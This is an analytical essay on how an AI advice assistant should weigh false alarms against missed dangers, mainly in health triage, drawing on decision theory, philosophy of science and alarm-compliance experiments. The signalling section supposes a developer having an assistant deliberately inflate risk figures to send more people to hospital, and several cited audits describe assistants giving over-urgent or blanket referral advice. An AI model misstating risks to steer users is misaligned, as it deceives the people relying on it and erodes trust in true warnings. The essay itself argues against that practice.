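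A person with a 3% risk would still benefit from going if only her own illness and the burden of the trip counted. An assistant that considers each user separately will therefore send all 400 people and do more harm overall than one that sends 200. Whether the assistant should hold back for the sake of strangers can't be decided by the formula. Hospital staff ration care this way every day, but someone who asks about her own symptoms may expect advice that puts her first. The conflict is much milder if the assistant can send the 3% group to a service with spare capacity, such as a clinic the next morning.

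Delays in emergency care can be deadly. In a report on Scotland, the Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM, 2026) estimates that there is one extra death for every 72 patients who spend 8 to 12 hours in an emergency department. Its report on England (RCEM, 2026) attributes 15,860 extra deaths in 2025 to long waits, almost ten times as many as in 2015.

But these figures don't measure how much delay a needless visitor causes. The college mainly blames full wards, which stop emergency departments from moving patients on. The Washington Times (2026) reports that hospital beds in England were 93.1% full on average, and on a typical day 12,906 patients were well enough to leave but still in hospital. A worried person who goes home the same evening takes up staff time but not a ward bed, so fewer false alarms would prevent only some of these deaths.

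### Have chatbots brought more patients in?

The claim that chatbots are filling emergency departments still rests on anecdote. MDLinx's *Is AI sending too many people to the ER?* (2026) collects Reddit comments by medical staff. An ambulance worker describes driving a patient to hospital who hadn't thought it was an emergency until a chatbot frightened them. During the trip, a critical call came in nearby. An emergency physician doesn't mind such visits, because deciding what counts as an emergency is the doctor's job, but resents patients who dispute the all-clear because an AI told them to suspect a brain bleed. A nurse practitioner suspects these are the same people who consulted WebMD twenty years ago.

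EMARKETER's *ChatGPT is showing up in patient appointments, healthcare providers report* describes a survey of 211 American healthcare providers. Of these, 38% said patients regularly bring in summaries written by ChatGPT, and 44% said patients' use of it adds confusion to appointments. Neither figure shows that those patients would have stayed at home without ChatGPT.

In surveys, many users say that AI kept them away from doctors. EMARKETER's *Consumers are letting chatbot advice decide whether they seek care* (2026) covers a May 2026 survey in which 37% of people who use AI for health advice said it had led them not to get care, while 30% said it had led them to get it, a gap too small to be sure of. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, describes a Gallup survey from late 2025 in which 14% of recent users said AI advice had led them to skip a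 visit in the past month. The respondents could not know which of the skipped visits would have been needless and which vital.

A survey reported by Medical Economics (2026) hints at rising demand for care, with 62% of the youngest American workers now going to an emergency room or urgent-care clinic when they need medical attention, up from 51% a year earlier. Three-quarters of them ask AI about their health first, but AI may not be the reason for the increase, since fewer than half have a regular doctor. A well-designed tool may reduce needless visits. Cheng (2026), in the medical news digest 2 Minute Medicine, summarises research on a symptom checker that left patients less uncertain and led them to use care more appropriately.

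### Scam warnings and crisis lines

Outside medicine, a false alarm can leave the user exposed to another danger. Suppose a bank texts a customer that someone is trying to empty her account, and her assistant wrongly tells her the text is a scam. If she deletes it, the thief can carry on. The false alarm may cost her as much as falling for a real scam, which puts the cost ratio near 1:1 and the threshold for warning near one half. The assistant can avoid most of this risk by telling her to ring the number on her bank card, which is safe whether or not the text is genuine. But an assistant that misjudges a bank's new message will probably do so for thousands of customers, who may all ring the bank on the same day.

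People who talk to an assistant about distress face a different kind of false alarm. Someone who mentions grief or loneliness and is given a suicide hotline number may feel that the assistant has refused to listen. If they learn that being open ends the conversation, they may hide their feelings next time, when they might be in real danger. Critics of automatic referral argue that it can do harm even though the user can ignore the number.

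*Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental-health answers, found advice to consult a professional in 95.5% of replies to patients who did not ask for a particular kind of treatment, and in 87.3% of replies to those who asked about an app. Such advice is milder than a hotline number and often sensible, but if nearly every reply includes it, it gives a person in danger little sign that their case is different.

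Changing the threshold for alarm won't help if the assistant misjudges which cases are more dangerous. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested a health assistant that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In cases involving suicidal thoughts, its crisis messages appeared more often when the patient named no method than when the patient named one, although clinicians usually treat a specific method as a sign of greater danger.

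### How large the harms are

Supporters of alarm can reply that people recover from most of these harms. A patient can pay off a bill, and worry usually fades, while a missed clot can kill. But a needless operation can also do permanent damage, and a stranger can die waiting for an ambulance delayed by a false alarm. Even so, advocates of restraint need to estimate how large each harm is and how often it happens, not just list the harms.

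In the earlier example of the sore calf, a needless trip to hospital did 5 units of harm and a miss did 60, so the threshold for going was a 7.7% risk. If the bill, the worry and the crowding double the harm of the trip, the threshold rises to about 14%, and if they triple it, to 20%. A woman with a 10% risk should then stay at home and watch the leg, or see a doctor the next day. The advice doesn't change for a woman with a 30% risk, who is still above the threshold, or for one with a 5% risk, who was already below it. Even a large correction changes the advice only for people whose risk lies between the old threshold and the new one.

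The estimate should also include only the harm that the assistant adds. Bob Wachter, chair of the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Axios that the question is what people would have done without the AI. If a frightened user would have gone to hospital anyway, the warning did her little harm. The harm also depends on what the assistant recommends. ChatGPT Health gave overly urgent advice in 64.8% of non-urgent test cases, according to The Medical Republic's *‘Dangerous’: ChatGPT Health fails to spot half of emergency cases*. But it mostly suggested a scheduled appointment and never an emergency department in those cases, so pricing each error at $646 would greatly overstate the harm.

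An assistant can also become less cautious without sparing people many false alarms. Heerschap and colleagues tested two triage tools, a prompted language model alone and a version with added fixed rules, on 10,030 cases from hospital records. The version with rules over-triaged slightly fewer patients (27.4% against 29.5%) but under-triaged many more (29.8% against 13.1%). It made about eight more misses for each false alarm it avoided, which is worthwhile only if a false alarm does more than eight times as much harm as a miss.

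## The case for leaving the weighing to the user

Some people think the user should choose the threshold for a warning. Advocates of alarm and advocates of restraint disagree about where to put it, but both want the assistant to choose. The assistant may know better than the woman with the sore calf how likely a clot is, but she knows better how hard a night in the emergency department would be on her. On this view, the assistant should either tell her the probability and let her decide, or find out how hard that night would be and advise her accordingly. Philosophers of science argued in the 1950s over the same division of labour between scientists and the people they advise.

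### Can an adviser report only probabilities?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid judging how bad an error would be. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on the consequences of being wrong. We would want far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had put the question to them that way.

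An assistant that writes "this isn't a clot" accepts a hypothesis in Rudner's sense. If the risk of a clot is 5%, the sentence would be true 19 times out of 20 but could still be bad advice.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argues that if accepting a hypothesis requires judging how bad a mistake would be, scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. A doctor wants it for children and a vet wants it for pet monkeys, and the same probability might be high enough for the monkeys but not for the children. A scientist who accepts or rejects the batch for everyone will then fail one of them. Jeffrey adds that adopting the strictest standard doesn't help, because that standard is wrong for everybody with less at stake. The scientist can either give the doctor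 and the vet the same probability and let them decide, or make a separate decision for each.

Jeffrey's remark about the strictest standard counts against an assistant that warns every user as if she had the most to lose. He made a similar complaint about the minimax rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In a simple choice between warning and silence, the rule would always warn if a miss is worse than a false alarm, however unlikely the danger. Jeffrey thought the rule made sense as a general policy only in a world arranged to hurt us, though he allowed that extreme caution is sometimes wise.

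Rudner had anticipated the proposal that scientists report only probabilities. A scientist who reports a probability of 5%, he wrote, has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and so must still judge the costs of being wrong. Jeffrey replied that it is not a scientist's job to accept any hypothesis, including that one, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. An assistant faces a similar problem in deciding when to stop checking, since it can always look up one more study or ask one more question. It should check more carefully when more is at stake, but that is no reason to raise or lower its estimate.

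Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists make these judgements earlier, while producing the evidence. Her main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and looked for liver tumours. Pathologists examined the slides from the female rats that year, again in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. They reached different counts from the same slides. The seven pathologists of 1990 could not agree on how to classify the growths, so they took a majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that count. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will probably make dioxin look safer than it is, and one who calls them all cancerous will make it look more dangerous. A regulator who sees only the final numbers cannot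 undo these choices.

Many messages to an assistant contain details that are as hard to classify as a borderline slide. The woman wrote that her calf was "slightly swollen". Suppose a clot is 8% likely if that counts as swelling and 3% likely if it doesn't. With the 7.7% threshold calculated earlier, whether she goes to hospital depends on the classification. But unlike a pathologist filling in a table, the assistant can include its doubt in the estimate. If a doctor would be as likely as not to call the leg swollen, it can report the average, 5.5%. It can't do this for every choice, since it also has to decide which patients to compare her with and which illnesses count as the danger. So Jeffrey's advice seems right as an aim, even if nobody can follow it fully.

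Philosophers still defend Rudner's conclusion in amended forms. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but revises it to apply to scientists who advise governments. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

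Advisers can slant their advice most easily through their choice of words. "A clot is unlikely" and "a clot is a real possibility" both fairly describe a 5% risk, but more people would probably go to hospital after hearing the second. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) cites research in which people interpreted such phrases in widely different ways, but more consistently when a range of probabilities appeared beside them. Giving the number with the words therefore reduces the adviser's influence, whether or not that influence was intended.

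### A number or plain advice

Bolton and Katok also ran their own experiment on how people use each kind of guidance. Students started each round of a computer game with 150 tokens and could lose 100 of them. They could avoid the risk by paying a fixed cost, 25 tokens for half of the students and 75 for the rest. The chance of a loss changed every round and averaged 50%, so a student who knew nothing else did best to pay if the cost was 25 and to take the risk if it was 75.

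Some students got no further information. Others saw the exact probability for the round, or advice to "take the cost" or "take the risk", or both. The advice followed the threshold rule, which meant paying when the chance of a loss was above 25% for students with the low cost and above 75% for those with the high cost. In the main study, 240 students played 100 rounds each for real money. The table shows the share of rounds in which they made the choice with the better expected result.

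| Cost of protection | Better choice in that round | No forecast | Probability only | Advice only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | Take the risk, as usual | 77% | 81% | 86% | 83% |
| 75 | Pay, against habit | 22% | 88% | 62% | 82% |
| 25 | Pay, as usual | 70% | 78% | 87% | 83% |
| 25 | Take the risk, against habit | 28% | 94% | 68% | 91% |

Students did a little better with plain advice than with a probability when the advice was to do what they would have done anyway, but much better with the probability when the situation called for a change. A student who faced the high cost in a round when she ought to pay is the closest match to a user who will stay at home unless somebody warns her. Of these students, 88% paid if they saw the probability and 62% if they saw only the advice. Bolton and Katok attribute much of the gap to earlier false alarms, which did more damage to bare advice.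 In a second study, with 118 students, seeing the probability made a clear difference to how often they chose well, but adding an explanation of how the advice was calculated did not.

The adviser in this game had no interests of its own and based its advice on each student's actual cost, which an assistant that gives everyone the same advice does not do. A single recommendation for both groups would have been wrong for one of them whenever the chance of a loss was between 25% and 75%. At 50%, following the wrong advice costs a student 25 tokens on average. Bolton and Katok mention in a note that users may differ in this way but set the problem aside, so their results probably understate the advantage of giving numbers to a mixed audience.

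In other respects, the game made numbers easier to use than they are in real life. The probabilities were exactly right, the costs were on the screen, and nobody was ill. The decision is much harder for a user who gets a 5% estimate from a poorly calibrated model and has never thought about how bad a clot would be for her.

### Why listeners discount an alarmist

A developer who wants more people to go to hospital may be tempted to have the assistant overstate the risk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled what happens when listeners see through this. In their model, a well-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. If the two want somewhat different things, the sender would gain by shading a precise report, so the receiver has no reason to take one at face value. Only coarse messages, which give a range in which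 the truth lies, remain credible. They can carry more information the closer the two parties' preferences are. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender with the same interests as the receiver can reveal everything, while one with directly opposed interests can convey nothing useful.

Suppose that of 100 people with a symptom, 80 have a 1% risk, 15 have a 5% risk and five have a 20% risk. All of them would go to hospital if they knew their risk was above 10%, but the developer wants everyone above 3% to go. With honest figures, only the five at 20% go. So the developer has the assistant quote 20% to the 15 people at 5% as well, and those who believe it go. But people who have learned that the assistant exaggerates can work out that the average risk among the 20 people told "20%" is 8.75%. That is below their threshold, so they stay at home, including the five who would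 have gone if the assistant had given everyone honest figures.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a penalty for misreporting, such as the risk of an audit. Senders still inflate almost everything, but receivers correct for it and are not deceived on average. A sender who becomes honest will be misread, because the receiver will correct an honest message too. A user who habitually halves an assistant's figures will read a truthful 10% as 5%. Inflation shrinks as the penalty grows, which suggests that regular public checks of an assistant's calibration would make its warnings more believable.

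These models assume that listeners understand the sender's motives. A new user of an assistant may not, so exaggeration might work on her for some time. People are also more honest than the theory implies. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* tested the theory from *Strategic Information Transmission* in the laboratory. As predicted, less information passed between players as their preferences diverged, but senders consistently revealed more of the truth than purely self-interested players would have.

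### Advice fitted to each user's costs

The second version of the view follows Jeffrey's other suggestion, which is to decide each case separately. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues argue that no weighting of the two errors is right for everyone, since a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight can reasonably want different trade-offs. They recommend that a system learn those priorities before it gives advice, either from the organisation that runs it or by asking.

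Suppose two users have the same symptoms and the same 5% chance of a dangerous illness. If either has the illness, going to hospital tonight would spare her a net 40 units of harm. One is insured and lives nearby, so a needless visit would do her 1 unit of harm. The other is uninsured and would have to pay the bill herself and lose a shift at work, so a needless visit would do her 4 units of harm.

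| | Insured user | Uninsured user |
|---|---|---|
| Warning threshold | 1/41, or 2.4% | 4/44, or 9.1% |
| Expected cost of staying at home | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Expected cost of going | 0.95 | 3.8 |
| Better advice at a 5% risk | Go | Stay |

Advice fitted to each member of the pair results in a total loss of 2.95 units, compared with 4 if both are told to stay and 4.75 if both are told to go. Fitting the advice reduces the loss only when the risk lies between the two thresholds.

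Many people will find the result in the table unfair. Of 1,000 uninsured users with a 5% risk, 50 are dangerously ill, and the assistant tells all 50 to stay at home while it sends insured users with the same risk to hospital. An assistant that tailored its advice this way would give poorer people fewer warnings about the same symptoms, in countries where they often already get worse care.

One defence is that sending the uninsured users would do them more harm than good on average, because it would prevent 2,000 units of harm from missed illness and impose 3,800 units through needless visits. But this defence depends on measuring the harm of a miss as carefully as the harm of a visit. An assistant that considers only the expense of a visit will systematically under-warn poor users, since someone with no savings and no sick pay may also suffer more from a missed illness. If the preventable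 harm is 160 units for her instead of 40, her threshold falls back to 2.4% and she should get the same warning as the insured user.

The user also can't object if the assistant guesses from her postcode or spelling that she can't afford a visit and leaves out the warning without telling her. The assistant would do better to tell both users that the risk is about 5%, tell the uninsured one that it leans toward waiting only because of what the visit would cost her, and look for a cheaper option. A free nurse helpline or a walk-in clinic that cut the cost of being seen from 4 units to 1 would make getting checked worthwhile for her too, provided it could detect and treat the illness equally well.

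### Asking before warning

Instead of warning the user or staying silent, the assistant can ask a question. Decision theorists call the expected benefit of an answer its value of information. This is the expected loss from the best advice without asking, minus the average expected loss from the best advice after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. *Value of Information* (2026) turns this into a policy for AI agents. The agent picks the question with the highest value after subtracting a fixed penalty for bothering the user, and stops asking when no question is worth that penalty. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) uses a similar rule, under which an answer has no information value if it doesn't change the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its possible next actions.

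Suppose the assistant asks the uninsured user whether one calf is clearly larger than the other. She has a 20% chance of saying yes, which would raise her risk to 17%, and an 80% chance of saying no, which would lower it to 2%. If she says yes, she should go, with an expected loss of 0.83 × 4, or 3.32. If she says no, she should stay, with an expected loss of 0.02 × 40, or 0.8. The average is 0.2 × 3.32 + 0.8 × 0.8, or about 1.3, compared with 2 if the assistant advises her without asking. Asking therefore reduces her expected loss by about 0.7 units, roughly a sixth of the burden of a needless visit and far more than the burden of typing an answer.

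Even a question that seems relevant is not worth asking if no answer would change the advice. For example, if learning the length of her flight would only move the risk to 4% or 6%, the assistant would give each user the same advice either way.

Asking about the calf can also make the users' different costs irrelevant. If the answer is yes, both the insured and the uninsured user should go, because 17% is above both thresholds, and if it is no, both should stay home, because 2% is below them. An assistant that doesn't know what a visit would cost the user can therefore sometimes advise her after asking only about her leg, which is easier to ask about than money. If her risk still falls between the two thresholds, the assistant should ask about the costs. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues have trained small models to detect when a cost is missing and withhold a decision.

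### Naming the signs that should prompt action

Doctors who send a patient home often tell her which symptoms mean she should seek care again, so that she can check for them later. They call this safety-netting. For the sore calf, the advice might be "go to the emergency department at once if the swelling gets worse, or if you become breathless or have chest pain".

Its value depends on how often the signs appear in time and whether the patient acts on them. Suppose that in 60% of real cases the uninsured user notices a sign and goes, and that the delay leaves her with 10 of the 40 units of harm. Suppose also that 5% of harmless cases produce the same signs and a needless visit. The expected cost is then:

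- 0.05 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 40) = 1.10 if the danger is real
- 0.95 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.19 if it is not

The total of 1.29 is well below the 2 units for plain advice to stay at home. If she acts on the signs only half the time, the total rises to about 1.65, still an improvement. For the insured user, the total is about 1.15 with the same conditional advice and 0.95 with going tonight, so the conditional advice would be worse than a warning she can easily afford to follow.

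The signs have to be specific. In this example, a sign is twelve times as common among people with the illness as among those without it, so having it raises the probability of illness from 5% to about 39%. "See a doctor if you're worried" doesn't help identify who is ill, because the people who ask are already worried. A long list of vague signs would bring back the false alarms the advice was meant to avoid.

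Timing limits the method outside medicine too. An assistant can safely tell a tenant to "get legal advice before signing if the landlord refuses to strike out this clause", because the refusal comes before the loss. A customer who receives a suspicious text can watch for a request to move money to a "safe account" or to read out a code. But if the sign to watch for is money missing from her account, the advice comes too late, and the assistant has to decide how strongly to warn her now.

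### Frightened and reluctant users

A common objection is that frightened people can't weigh odds. The students in Bolton and Katok's game handled probabilities fairly well, but they were risking a few cents a round. Their results suggest that showing both the probability and the advice is a sensible compromise, since students who saw both came close to whichever format worked better alone in every row of the table. A frightened user also doesn't have to do the arithmetic herself. She can tell the assistant how hard it would be to get to a hospital tonight and let it work out what follows.

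Her fear may also be a real loss rather than a mistake. If a night of worrying at home counts as a loss of 2 units and a scan would spare her that, her expected loss is 4 if she stays home and 3.8 if she goes, so she should go. If reassurance relieved her worry, staying home would again be the better choice. An assistant that considers only the illness would leave her worry out of this comparison.

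Other users play down their risks because they want permission to stay at home. If the insured user says that a visit would be a great burden when it wouldn't, she gets the uninsured user's advice, and at a 5% risk her expected loss rises from 0.95 to 2. The harm is limited because the assistant would still tell her to go if the risk were above 9.1%. Leaving out a symptom is more dangerous because it lowers the assistant's estimate of the risk, so the assistant can miss the danger whatever threshold it uses. It can guard against this by asking directly about the most important symptoms and telling her which answers would change its advice.

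The user's own weighing also has less authority when someone else would bear the harm, as when a parent asks about a child's fever or a driver asks whether a new medicine makes it unsafe to drive. The parent's lost evening matters, but the child did not agree to risk meningitis to save it. An assistant then has good reason to limit how far the user's stated concerns about a false alarm can raise its threshold for warning.

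The last objection, again Rudner's, is that an assistant can't hand over every judgement, because it must at least decide which dangers to mention. Nobody wants a list of every illness that can cause a sore calf, with a probability beside each. Suppose that reading about a clot does a healthy user 0.1 units of harm through worry, and spares a user who has one 20 units of harm on average, since only some readers will act on it. Mentioning a clot is then worthwhile if its probability is above 0.1/20.1, or about 0.5%. That is far below either user's threshold for going to hospital, but somebody at the company still has to set it before any user has explained what she cares about.

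## Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning? Models and experiments

Many advocates of restraint argue that people who hear too many false alarms start ignoring warnings, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. If the effect is strong, an assistant that warns readily may protect fewer people than one that misses more dangers. A model from weather forecasting gives an idea of how far the warning threshold should rise in that case. Experiments have often found the effect, but its size depends on whether people can check an alarm and on what other information the warning includes.

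### A threshold that allows for disbelief

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) assign dollar values to the losses in the fable. Six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run to help, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each. The boy should therefore call whenever the chance of a wolf is above 60/600, or 10%, and as many as 90% of his calls could be false. The villagers stopped responding when about 67% of his calls had been false.

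To allow for such villagers, Roulston and Smith add a compliance rate, q, which is the share of people who act on a warning. As in the basic cost-loss rule, C is the cost of protection, L the loss without it and p the probability of danger:

expected cost of warning = q × C + (1 − q) × p × L

expected cost of silence = p × L

The first minus the second is q × (C − pL), so the best threshold is still C/L if compliance is fixed.

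The best threshold rises if false alarms reduce compliance. Let t be the warning threshold and c the ratio C/L. Roulston and Smith first assume that the adviser's probabilities are accurate and that every value from 0 to 1 comes up equally often. The share of warnings that prove false is then (1 − t)/2, and the average cost, as a fraction of L, is:

J = 1/2 − q × [(1 − t²)/2 − c(1 − t)]

The 1/2 is the average loss if nobody ever takes precautions. In the square bracket, the first term is the loss that the warnings would prevent if everyone heeded them, and the second is what the precautions would cost. The simplest assumption about compliance is q = t, so that 30% of people heed an adviser whose threshold is 30%. The cost is lowest where the derivative of J is zero:

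3t²/2 − 2ct + c − 1/2 = 0

best t = [2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3)] / 3

When a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, c is 1/11 and the best threshold rises from 9% to about 59%. Even if precautions are almost no burden, the best threshold is about 58%.

These figures depend on the harsh assumption that q = t, which means only 9% of people would heed an adviser with a 9% threshold. Roulston and Smith chose it because it simplifies the algebra, and they say the true relationship is poorly understood. They also try q = t^λ, where λ measures how intolerant people are of false alarms and λ = 0 means everyone always complies. With λ at 0.2 and c at 0.01, raising the threshold from 1% to 30% increases compliance from 40% to 79% and halves the average cost.

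Moving to the best threshold helps much less when high probabilities are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms. It then cuts the average cost by less than 5%, because people respond only to near-certain warnings, which the adviser can hardly ever give. Many questions to assistants give too little information for a confident warning. For example, a description of a sore calf rarely makes a clot likely. The rise from 9% to 59% is therefore a poor guide for such questions.

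The model also assumes that misses don't damage trust, and that people respond as readily to a warning that barely passes the threshold as to one at 95%. Roulston and Smith prefer that forecasters publish probabilities. They argue that a forecaster who does this doesn't need to guess how people will react to false alarms and should report an honest best estimate.

### Assistants A and B with imperfect compliance

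In the earlier comparison, Assistant A caught 190 of 200 dangers and raised 2,940 false alarms, while Assistant B caught 160 and raised 784. Suppose half of A's users act on its warnings and 90% of B's do, and a false alarm does no harm if the user ignores it.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers caught, out of 200 | 190 | 160 |
| Share of users who heed a warning | 50% | 90% |
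| People protected | 95 | 144 |
| False alarms that users act on | 1,470 | 706 |
| Total harm at 100:1, if everyone heeds | 3,940 | 4,784 |
| Total harm at 100:1, with these shares | 11,970 | 6,306 |

Assistant A, which detects more dangers, now protects fewer people than B. About 76% of A's users would have to heed it for A to protect as many. More generally, A protects more people as long as its compliance rate is at least 84% of B's. If a missed danger does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, about 85% of A's users would have to heed it for total harm to be as low as with B, because acting on false alarms also does some harm.

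The 50% and 90% figures are invented. It would take an experiment to find out whether real users would respond this differently to the two assistants.

### Responding to alarms that are usually false

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote the first major treatment of the subject, *Cry Wolf* (1984). Mackie's briefing note *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (2023) distinguishes a single false alarm from repeated ones. If people understand why an alarm was false, they usually respond to the next one as readily as before. An assistant could easily explain, for instance, that a strained muscle and a clot can feel the same, provided the user comes back to say what the scan found.

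Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, gave 138 students a task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. About 10% answered every alarm or none. Making the alarms more urgent changed response rates only modestly.

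Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If three-quarters of alarms are true and both errors are equally bad, answering every alarm is right 75% of the time, while answering a random three-quarters is right only 62.5% of the time. About 6% of assistant A's warnings are justified and 17% of B's, so matching these rates would protect only about 12 people out of 200 with A and about 27 with B.

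In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) tested alarms nearly as unreliable as A's. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant where an alarm flagged faulty containers. The students were split into groups in which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true, and they knew roughly how reliable their alarm was. By the second half, the 10% group responded to only 16% of alarms, while the 70% and 90% groups responded to nearly all. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten.

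But these students had good reason to ignore the alarms. They gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, whichever way they erred, so responding was worthwhile only when an alarm was more likely true than false. An experiment that penalizes both kinds of error equally can't show whether people would also ignore a 10% chance of a blood clot.

In the second experiment, 80 other students could take about eight seconds to check each alarm against an image of the container. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Of the 32 students in the two groups with the least reliable alarms, none ignored nearly all of them, and only two ignored more than half in the later block. When Manzey and colleagues made checking take about 14 seconds, only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms. But a heavier workload changed the pattern in a fourth experiment.

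With checking to do, students got less of their other work done than those in the first experiment. Still, the result supports giving people a quick way to test a warning. A bank customer who can ring the number on her card has less reason to ignore an assistant that often suspects scams. The woman with the sore calf can compare the size of her two legs as a partial check, but only a scan is conclusive.

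### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

The engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is holding back when it stays silent. In principle, false alarms should damage only compliance, and misses should damage only reliance. For an AI assistant, the equivalent of silence is usually reassurance, such as "this is probably a strain". If false alarms also weaken reliance, users will ignore some of the assistant's warnings and also go to hospital after being told they needn't.

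Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* with 32 students who kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge for faults. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third had an alarm that caught all 40 faults but also sounded 32 times when there was no fault. A fourth had an alarm that never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 faults.

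Students with the false-alarm-prone system took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect one. They still responded to 93% of true alarms, so they were mostly pausing to double-check. Yet they told faults from normal readings less accurately than students with no alarm. They also steered worse while the alarm was silent, apparently because they kept glancing at the gauge, although silence from this alarm always meant nothing was wrong. An alarm that missed faults made students less willing to trust its silence, but no less willing to respond when it sounded.

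Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler later found much the same lopsided pattern in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*. They asked 60 students to look for the digit 3 in blurred images, a task meant to resemble screening luggage. A red or green light before each image suggested whether the digit was there. Making the green light less accurate did not change how students responded to red. But when only 75% of red lights were correct, students stopped relying on green ones, even though 90% of those were correct.

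Other experiments contradict this. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students trusted a green light that was usually right, no matter how many red lights were false. In the second, the group whose alarms were false 90% of the time trusted green lights the most. Participants in that experiment could look for themselves, as people could with the gauge and the blurred images, so being able to look doesn't by itself explain why false alarms undermined reliance in some experiments and not others.

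Another possible explanation is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that most of these studies used difficult detection tasks, and cites one in which easily visible misses and false alarms did similar damage to trust. But when Wiczorek and colleagues told students after every image whether they had been right, false alarms still did more damage. The evidence that false alarms reduce compliance is much stronger than the evidence that they make people distrust reassurance.

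### False alarms compared with stated probabilities

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested whether raising the warning threshold improves compliance, as Roulston and Smith's model predicts. LeClerc's doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes the experiment in detail. Students played road managers who decided on each of 60 winter nights whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money and failing to salt before a frost cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of frost was above 20%. A computer aid recommended salting when the chance of frost reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Half of those with the aid also saw the probability of frost. The analysis covered 354 students.

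The last two columns give the average expected cost of the students' decisions per night, so lower is better.

| Aid's threshold | Share of salting advice that proved false | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Cost with advice only | Cost with advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

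Students who had only a temperature forecast did as badly as those whose aid had the 10% threshold, at $1,084. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% saved $16 a night, a difference that could easily be chance, and did not significantly change trust or compliance. Keeping the threshold at 20% and adding the probability saved $59 and made students follow the advice more often. Based on the published averages, the first saving is about 0.2 standard deviations and the second about 0.9.

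Compliance fell at the 40% threshold, although students said they trusted that aid no less. This doesn't fit the model, in which compliance always rises with the threshold. But LeClerc's measure also counts compliance with advice not to salt, and an aid that waits for a 40% risk gives such advice on many nights when salting is worthwhile. Students may have been right to overrule it. The experiment also varied the share of false advice only from 53% to 68%, so it is weak evidence about an assistant whose warnings are false 94% of the time.

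Seeing a probability can also discourage people from acting. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, salting was worthwhile above a risk of about 17%, but at risks of 17% to 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature. The woman with the sore calf might react the same way to "a 10% chance of a clot". That is a reason to give her plain advice along with the number, as Bolton and Katok's results also suggest.

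A much larger experiment found only a small cry-wolf effect. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024) recruited 2,000 people in the UK for a game of ten seasons. Each season, players had 500 points, which they would lose if extreme weather struck and they had no protection. They saw a forecast, then said how much they would pay for protection. For nine seasons, one group saw accurate forecasts, another saw forecasts prone to false alarms and a third saw forecasts prone to misses. In the tenth, all three groups saw an accurate forecast, so their responses could be compared fairly.

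| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Average payment after a warning | Average payment without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 | 170 |
| Prone to false alarms | 305 | 170 |
| Prone to misses | 349 | 202 |

A history of false alarms reduced the amount people would pay after a warning by about 8%, or 0.20 standard deviations. It had no effect when there was no warning, which is further evidence against the idea that false alarms make people trust the absence of a warning less. The probability in the forecast had a larger effect, between 0.2 and 1.09 standard deviations. People who had seen many false alarms raised their offers about as much as everyone else when the stated risk was higher.

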